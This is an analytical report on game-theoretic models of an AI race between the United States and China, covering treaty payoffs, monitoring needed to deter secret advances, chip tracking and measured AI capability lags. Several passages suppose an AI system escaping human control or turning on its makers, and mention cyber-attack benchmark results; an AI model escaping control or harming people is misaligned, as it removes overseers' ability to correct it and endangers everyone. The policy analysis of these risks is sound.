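*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, weighs the benefit of winning the race against the danger of accelerating it. In its model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the system, new weapons or war.

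A country gains by accelerating while the other is careful if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > shared cost

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, for example, the left side is 2. With a shared cost of 1, each country gets 6 if both are careful and 5 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and the careful country gets 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, accelerating alone gives only 5, and the result is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather be careful as long as the other is.

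A race can still happen in the second case. Once one country accelerates, both bear the shared cost whatever the other does, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too, whether that cost is 3 or 3,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends a similar idea, arguing that players who fear coming second will race however large the catastrophe might be. In the RAND model, the countries race in this case only if each expects the other to, so a treaty that both trusted could prevent it.

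Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from their AI industries in the meantime. Mutual care must then earn each country enough more per round than accelerating alone would to make up for the temptation. If the temptation is 1 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, the difference must be 0.11 per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must be 1. An agreement that held while AGI seemed distant could therefore fail as its arrival came closer. It is also unclear why care would earn more before then, since faster development usually brings better products sooner.

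The countries could threaten to accelerate permanently after a breach, much like the endless punishment in Downs and colleagues' model of tariffs. But the game and the punishment both end when AGI arrives, so the threat does little to deter a country that expects to build AGI soon.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, is more pessimistic about cooperation. It begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of striking first each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only once the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated rounds can help cooperation in the earlier RAND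 model but hurt it in this one, so it would be unwise to rely on a long relationship to restrain two AI powers.

### Gan's payoffs: survival and control

Gan's formulas for the four payoffs C, T, R and S separate two things a country cares about. Y is the value it puts on surviving, whoever ends up in control. Z is the extra value it puts on having control itself. A country that advances while its rival stays paused gets all of Z. If both pause or both race, it gets a share χ of Z.

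The chance of catastrophe is p<sub>0</sub> if neither country advances, p<sub>1</sub> if one does and p<sub>2</sub> if both do. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z. Advancing costs c, and pausing costs a smaller amount d. The payoffs are then:

C = (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)(Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(Y + χZ) − c

S = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)Y − d

As an illustration, Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at one half. The chances of catastrophe are 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and the costs are 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. This gives C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, a prisoner's dilemma. Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so it is worth seeing what happens when Z changes. With the other inputs fixed, the formulas reduce to

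T − C = 0.35Z − 0.7

The table is an original calculation from the same formulas.

| Value of control (Z) | C | T | R | S | Temptation (T − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

If control is worth nothing, a country does better by obeying the treaty, whatever its rival does. According to the EPA's figures, the United States was in this position under the ozone treaty. The temptation to cheat is zero at Z = 2, where control is worth twice as much as survival alone, and grows steadily as Z rises above 2. The payoffs at Z = 4 are the ones used in the earlier calculation, where the non-punitive rule needed a 93 per cent chance of detection.

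The temptation grows by only 0.35 for each unit of Z because a country that pauses keeps half of the control. A country that expected to keep less would have more reason to cheat. At Z = 4, the temptation is 1.06 for a country with a 40 per cent share and 0.34 for a rival with 60 per cent, so the country that is behind would be about three times as tempted as the leader under the same treaty.

The formulas assume that a successful breach delivers all of Z. This is a large assumption, because how much of Z the cheating state gains depends on how long its lead in AI lasts.

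### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma. They agree with advocates of racing, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if so, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

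Such an advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that expected this might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Better security against spies would give the rival more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the research.

Even without a war, the winner might lose control of the AI system it had built. To overpower every army and every competing AI system, the technology would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this speed and the pressure of a race would make a loss of control more likely, though they do not estimate how likely. Losing control would also do more damage, because a system able to defeat the world's armies would threaten the country that made it. If the system stayed under control, the few people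 who commanded it could overpower their own country's institutions, and might end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state would then cheat only if it thought the other was cheating, so verification could be "far from perfect" and the treaty would probably need little enforcement. If they are right, a procedure like the ozone treaty's might be enough, because it would mostly have to reassure states that already wanted to obey.

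Several others reach similar conclusions. Scher warns that a superintelligence would kill its makers, which implies that T could be the worst payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

But the argument is weaker for a secret breach than for an open race, because a rival will not attack a project it does not know about. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project of this size would be almost impossible to hide. If so, the fear of discovery deters cheating, and the treaty still depends on good detection. The danger to democracy may not deter cheating either, because a ruler who expected to command the system might see that concentration of power as a benefit. A government that thinks it can keep its project secret would therefore obey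 the treaty mainly for fear of losing control of the system.

### How dangerous must a breach be?

Gan's formulas show how strong that fear has to be. Keep Z at 4 and the other inputs as before, but raise p<sub>1</sub>, the chance that a lone advance ends in catastrophe. T falls below C once

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × 5 − 0.8 < 2.5

which means p<sub>1</sub> > 34 per cent. Just above that point R is still 1.0 and S is about 0.46, so a country would race if it expected its rival to, but would obey if it trusted the rival. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. This too is an original calculation, and Gan keeps to inputs for which cheating pays.

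The larger the prize, Z, the higher the risk of losing control must be to make obeying the better choice. The risk must exceed 45 per cent at Z = 10, but the threshold never rises above 55 per cent, however large Z is, because a country that obeys keeps half of the control. At Z = 4, a government that thinks its engineers have a two-in-three chance of keeping control is close to the threshold, while one that puts the chance at 90 per cent would clearly gain by cheating.

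Greater fear of a race can weaken a treaty. Suppose a government thinks a single project is fairly safe, with p<sub>1</sub> at 20 per cent, but an open race would be much more dangerous. At Z = 4, once p<sub>2</sub> passes 53 per cent, R falls below S, so the victim of a breach would do better to stay paused than to join the race. A cheat who knew this could advance without fear of a response. Game theorists call this situation "chicken". A treaty that relies on the threat of a renewed race therefore works only if its members want to avoid the race but would still join it after a breach.

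Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study the same switch with a model in which a catastrophe can be worse than a rival's victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nothing is worse than a rival's victory when enmity is full. Two states either race, with a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control, or pause, which is slower but safe. A safe win is worth 1 and, in a winner-take-all race, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both states an amount measured relative to the value of a safe win.

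According to the formulas, equally matched states that are fairly sure the technology is possible would each race whatever the other did if the cost were below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. So to prefer restraint, a government has to regard catastrophe as clearly worse than defeat, but not as infinitely bad.

Unequal states have different dividing lines. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both chose the same policy, it would be willing to pause alongside its rival even if a catastrophe were no worse than defeat. The state behind would still cheat unless the cost of a catastrophe was above 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when a cautious leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it. As in the calculation from Gan's formulas, the state behind is harder to keep from cheating.

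Katzke and Futerman assume that governments see defeat and extinction as equally bad. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government with those values would race. The two papers' conclusions differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about what a treaty would achieve. Katzke and Futerman assume that under restraint nobody builds superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that pause still compete, but more slowly, and each still faces an even chance of total defeat.

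MIRI's draft treaty would flatly prohibit superintelligence, while Finke's would raise a ceiling on training in steps. Governments would find a rising ceiling easier to agree to, but a government that expects the race to resume may see the treaty mainly as a chance to prepare.

### When governments believe different things

The payoffs in these models represent what each government believes it would gain or lose. The models mostly assume that the United States and China hold the same beliefs, though they may not. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limits of their work, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how much harm a catastrophe would do for later research.

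An original example with Gan's formulas shows how one government's low estimate of the risk can be enough to put both in a race. Let Z be 4, and suppose both governments put the risk of an open race at 40 per cent. The first puts the risk of a lone advance at 20 per cent, and the second puts it at 40 per cent. For the first, cheating is worth 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5, so it is tempted to cheat. For the second, cheating is worth only 2.2, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so it would keep the treaty if it trusted its partner. But if it knows what the first government believes, it will expect a breach and race too, because racing is then worth 1.0 and holding back alone only 0.4.

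Two frightened governments would still need to trust each other. In this example, the second government does better by obeying only if it thinks the other is at least 67 per cent likely to obey. If it put the risk of a lone advance at 35 per cent, just past the threshold, it would need to be 92 per cent sure. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, about 11 per cent is enough. Their optimism about imperfect verification therefore depends on mutual restraint being worth five times as much as a successful breach, and they offer those numbers only as an illustration.

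Katzke and Futerman give an example of how suspicion of a rival can outweigh the danger of building a superintelligence. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of one it built. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, although it knows the project might kill everyone.

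Roussel and colleagues think opinion is moving towards agreement among governments that the danger is high. They cite polls in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about the payoffs in a race, because polls measure what the public fears, and a government can fund a safety institute while trying to win. In July 2025 the White House gave its AI plan the title *Winning the Race*.

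A government also cannot prove what it believes. One that planned to cheat would have good reason to sound frightened, so that its rival would relax. Consultation and assistance could help two governments that both feared a breach reassure each other, but would do little to restrain one that was confident of keeping control.

### Laboratory games with an uncertain threshold

People may behave differently from the calculating players in a model. Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested a related problem in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), with students playing for real money.

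The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a disaster, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip also paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In some groups, everyone knew that they would each lose €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In others, the computer would pick the threshold at random between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, the players could propose a target for the group and make non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

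Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how much money they would lose by missing it. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed and disaster became almost certain. Students in these groups tended to propose more than they pledged and to pledge more than they paid.

The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each. The last player can pay €6 for 15 chips and save everyone, or keep the €6 and lose €15. Paying is better, so the players have a trust dilemma and mainly need to coordinate. When the threshold is uncertain, an extra €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is worth at most €0.15 to the player who buys it, plus the €0.05 payment, so the player loses at least €0.80. The chip is worth up to €2 to the group, but no player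 has reason to buy it, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs described above, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips.

The results are good evidence that people respond to this kind of uncertainty roughly as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence about how governments would respond. The students played for small sums and could not inspect or punish one another, whereas governments negotiate for years and can do both. Two players also coordinate more easily than ten, so the United States and China might do better than the students did. But a student who held back saved only a few euros, and no student could win control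 over the rest of the group. The game would probably have gone worse with such a prize.

AI resembles the version with the uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to produce a system that people could not control, and the amount changes as algorithms improve. A treaty can set an exact limit, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft, but governments still would not know where the danger begins. The students contributed enough when they knew that falling one chip short would cost them €15, whereas a government tempted to exceed the limit can reason, perhaps correctly, that one more training run will probably be safe.

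## A worked model: the time and monitoring needed to deter a secret advance

A secret advance takes time to give an advantage, and a rival that discovers it early enough can still respond. The payoffs C, T, R and S leave this out, so Gan adds a response window and works out how much monitoring a treaty would need to make obeying it the better choice. The model is meant to test proposals like Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In that scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

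### Two tests for an agreement

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and each gets a payoff of R. If it accepts, both first pay for the monitoring, then each secretly decides whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, inspectors may find out in time for the other to respond, either by resuming development or by continuing to wait. If it resumes, each gets R. If it waits, the country that advanced gets T, as it would if undetected.

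Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month it would produce during a secret advance. If the response window is w months, inspectors have a 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup> chance of finding the advance in time. With m at 0.1 and a 12-month window, for example, the chance is 70 per cent.

A cheat therefore gets T with probability e<sup>−mw</sup> and R otherwise, while a country that obeys gets C. Obeying is at least as good when

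m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

This condition adds time to the earlier one on the chance of detection and leaves out the cost of the attempt. The fraction compares how much a successful cheater gains relative to an open race with how much both countries gain from the treaty. A larger fraction requires more monitoring, and halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

The second test is whether both countries will pay. If each unit of m costs a country η, it gains by joining only when

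m ≤ (C − R) / η

A treaty can hold only if some level of monitoring passes both tests for both countries. Even then the treaty may fail, because each country would race if it expected the other to.

### The baseline example

Gan's illustrative payoffs are again C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, so ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. The follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, but it has less left to learn this way as the gap closes.

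With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319 findings a month. A surprisingly weak inspectorate could meet this rate. It would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding one within the window. That is enough because failure lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.5, while success raises it by only 0.7. On average cheating brings 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as obeying.

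A country might still cheat because it overrated its own secrecy or valued control more than the treaty's designers had assumed, and it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The other country may well want better protection. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum needed for deterrence. But Gan sets η at 27, so each country would accept at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month, which leaves a 51 per cent chance of success. Even the minimum needed for deterrence uses up more than half of what each country gains from the treaty.

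In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, ξ is negative, so deterrence needs no monitoring. Inspectors would mainly establish initial trust, which would then grow as each side watched the other keep the treaty. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, weak monitoring is enough only because finding a violation ends the treaty. The treaty also becomes harder to sustain over time, rather than easier.

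### Why the window shrinks

The two tests meet at a response window of 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the real window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the treaty is worth to the countries paying for it.

The window starts at 12 months but shrinks, because the countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. Both countries' best models stay frozen, so the visible gap between them doesn't change, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap sooner.

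| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from obeying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1.0. The window reaches its critical length after 18.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspectors. A fixed standard for how quickly inspectors must work also goes out of date. Inspectors who took ten months to find an advance would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but if it began at month 12, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

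Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in this example. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the related objection that the plan builds up huge amounts of computing power, which would speed up an uncontrolled race if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project has since suggested studying a version that limits chips more and algorithms less, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce. The window in Gan's model would no longer shrink if the stock of chips stayed constant.

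Another approach is to fix the length of the window and adjust everything else. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, bases this approach on the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Permitted AI would have to stay two to three years short of gravely dangerous capabilities, so that even a badly wrong estimate would probably leave a year to react. If a better algorithm leaked, the treaty's authority could order countries to destroy their strongest models. This would protect the window, but it would require governments to give up much more than a simple freeze would, possibly including models they already relied on.

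### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

Gan varies the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
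| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |
| The leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |

The figure for cheaper monitoring is the highest possible in this example. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 too little time would remain for a secret advance to succeed before the pause ends.

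Closely matched rivals have the least time. A follower that had the leader's computing power but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement between these two countries possible, whereas in the main example it only prolongs the treaty.

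If the two countries are exactly level, a cheat pulls ahead on the first day, and no amount of monitoring can prevent it. How long an agreement can last then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can begin. If the lead must be nine months, an agreement can last until month 5.7, and if it must be twelve, until month 12.4.

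A follower with a small share of control is more tempted to cheat and gains less from the treaty, so it will pay for less monitoring. The agreement lasts 10.8 months if the leader's share is 55 per cent, but 25.7 months if it is 45 per cent. A leading country could therefore make a treaty last longer by conceding some of its advantage.

Matched safety research is the closest thing in the model to the ozone treaty's assistance. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, bringing the follower up to the leader's level reduces the risk of catastrophe by 32 per cent. Applied to the game, this lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and cuts the critical window to 5.44 months. Even this small rise in C makes cheating less attractive and makes both countries willing to pay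 more for inspectors. The help would have to stop after a breach so that a cheat would not benefit from it.

### A larger prize cuts both ways

In Gan's formulas, a bigger prize for dominance makes a treaty harder to keep, but only up to a point. The table below shows an original calculation that varies only Z, the value of control. The dates in the last column come from Gan's figures for the shrinking window.

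| Value of control (Z) | Temptation (T − C) | Gain from the treaty (C − R) | Chance of detection needed | Critical window (months) | Agreement lasts until about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% | 6.9 | Month 19 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 50% | 8.9 | Month 11 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 54% | 8.7 | Month 12 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 62% | 6.7 | Month 20 |

At Z = 20 the temptation to cheat is nine times as large as in the baseline, yet the agreement lasts slightly longer. A country that obeys the treaty keeps half of the control, and the treaty makes it less likely to lose that half in a catastrophe. As control becomes more valuable, the amount each country will spend to protect its share keeps growing. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also rises, but never above 70 per cent.

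This result depends on equal shares of control. If the follower can expect only 40 per cent, its critical window at Z = 10 is about 13 months, longer than the 12 it starts with, so the agreement could not begin.

It also depends on restraint becoming more valuable along with cheating. If T rises while the other payoffs stay the same, no agreement can begin once T passes about 3.92, less than a quarter above its baseline value. At T = 10 the critical window would be 32 months. These payoffs would describe a government that saw parity with its rival as worth little more than it is today, expected an open race to end in stalemate, and valued sole dominance highly. So the size of the prize matters less than whether a country can enjoy part of it while keeping the treaty.

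### If the treaty forbids or delays a response

All these results assume that once inspectors catch one country cheating, the other is allowed to resume development and will want to. If the treaty made the other country stay paused, the cheater would continue and get T even after being caught. Cheating would then be worth 3.2 with or without inspectors, so no amount of monitoring could deter it.

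A delay does the same damage more gradually, since each month of waiting shortens the response window by a month. At the start of the pause, the example can absorb a delay of 12 − 6.89 = 5.1 months. UNEP's published ozone procedure allows three months for a reply and up to six months before the Implementation Committee receives the file. If two AI powers had to remain paused for those six months, their agreement could never begin. A three-month wait would let it last until about month 7.

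Deterrence also requires expensive monitoring if a caught cheat is simply returned to compliance, as the ozone parties usually try to do. The chance of detection must then be 93 per cent, as calculated earlier. Over a 12-month window, that means 0.22 findings a month, seven times the baseline and four times the rate either country would pay for.

The accused country could still explain itself, and the parties could offer it help, while its rival was already free to restart. Deterrence in Gan's model depends on the injured country staying free to act, not on a committee convicting anyone. A procedure modelled on the ozone treaty might take that freedom away simply by being slow.

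The threat to restart is credible in the baseline, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But when Gan uses the simulated risks for the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather tolerate a breach than race. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. With a much lower risk estimate of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the treaty is worth so little that it can hold only for the first few days unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

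Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested a different response. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, if the deal broke down, the computing power built since it began would be destroyed. Each country might hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or both might put new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Destroying the new computing power could be faster than restarting a race, and it would undo the build-up of chips that shortens the window. But each government would have to give its main rival a way to cripple its AI industry, and a false alarm could do great damage.

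### How far to trust the numbers

The 12-month window assumes that the follower's ordinary national programme continues in secret. If inspectors are already monitoring most chips, a cheat has far fewer to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario as giving such a project less than a 10 per cent chance of success. Gan's 68 per cent is much higher because it is based only on a cheat staying hidden for a year, whereas a project with few chips must also progress fast enough.

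How much a shortage of chips slows research is uncertain. In a post about further work on *Plan A*, the group guesses that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an AI-driven burst of progress sixfold, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Under Gan's formula, the same cut would slow a country's own research only about threefold. If the group is right, small secret projects are less dangerous than the formula suggests. But growth in computing power during a pause would also help a large secret programme more, so the time available to catch one might shrink faster.

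The estimate that inspectors could find almost every chip may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as violations require less computing capacity, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers at Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but ownership does not show where the chips are. Governments with inspectors, sales records and spies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks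 only when the agreement began.

Gan's steady rate of findings may not describe such a search well, because it gives inspectors the same chance of success every month, however long they have already looked. In reality, they may be able to spot some hidden sites within weeks and have no method that can reveal others. If their methods could not reveal half of all possible sites, no increase in monitoring would raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would still deter a country with the baseline payoffs, which needs only 32 per cent, but not one with Z at 10.

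In the model, every finding of a violation is also correct. Many models of inspection allow for false alarms as well as missed violations, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes. Suppose each country had a 1 per cent chance every month of being wrongly found in violation, and any finding restarted the race. An agreement that both countries were keeping would then have a 21 per cent chance of collapsing within a year. Consultation would prevent some of these mistakes, so the delay it causes, which weakens deterrence, also has a benefit that Gan's model leaves out.

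The model covers one round of decisions between two countries. Gan thinks repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since each side would have more to lose. A third country could make it harder by catching up while the other two were paused. The monitoring cost includes only resources, not the military secrets a country might expose by letting inspectors in.

The dates also depend on the payoffs, which are illustrative. If the temporary lead from a breach in this example brought little lasting power, T would be much lower, and the treaty might need few inspectors or none.

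## Measurements of AI leads: whether one breach could bring lasting dominance

A breach of an AI treaty could bring lasting dominance only if the cheating state got ahead, stayed ahead and turned its lead into power over other states. Writers on the AI race often treat these three conditions as one, and take test scores as evidence that the leader would dominate. Researchers have measured AI leads fairly well since 2023, but it is much less certain how long a lead would last after a secret breach, or how much power it would bring.

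### How far ahead American models are

Researchers usually measure a lead as the number of months since the leading side first released a model that scored as well as the other side's best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for every day from 2023 to late 2025, using an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, a method borrowed from school examinations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a later Chinese model.

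Other estimates compare "closed" models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap closely resembles the national one. The most recent figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

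| Estimate by | Models compared with the leaders | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese), April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Chinese), June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

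The six-month lag that Gan assumes is well within this range. The estimates use different tests, so the table does not show that China is steadily catching up. A lag also grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released it for download on 4 November.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months instead of four. The average difference between the two was 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

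The choice of tests matters even more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind. CAISI, which included tests that developers had not seen, put the lag at eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to the public tests.

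A gap in scores can be more misleading than a gap in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. CAISI's results show that a small average gap can hide large differences between tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on school mathematics competitions, but it solved 32 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of success.

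In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, outranked a recent American flagship in a popular chatbot ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later the British and American testing institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, with 41 known software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A government worried about military advantage would learn more from these results than from the chatbot ranking.

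Open-weight models are still only months behind the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The institute warns that this estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match two especially strong American models released in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer Chinese model.

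Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It finds that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, which can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. That is a commercial advantage, but it is far from dominance. Several American companies also share the lead. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch's index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February.

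All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Chinese companies may do so too. A state that meant to cheat would hide its best models, so its progress would not show up in public scores.

### What closes a gap

A company that is behind rarely has to repeat everything the leader did. It can read published research, hire the leader's staff, copy from the leader's models or buy more chips. Yonghui Wu, a senior researcher at Google, moved to the Chinese company ByteDance in 2025 to run its AI research. Sometimes knowing that an idea works is enough. OpenAI released its first model that reasons through a problem before answering in September 2024 and kept the method secret. DeepSeek released R1, a rival reasoning model, in January 2025, and by Raschka's measure it was 130 days behind.

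Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reported that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Analysts said the gap had narrowed partly because of distillation and partly because the Chinese companies had become more efficient. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that a crackdown on distillation and limits on chip exports might together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

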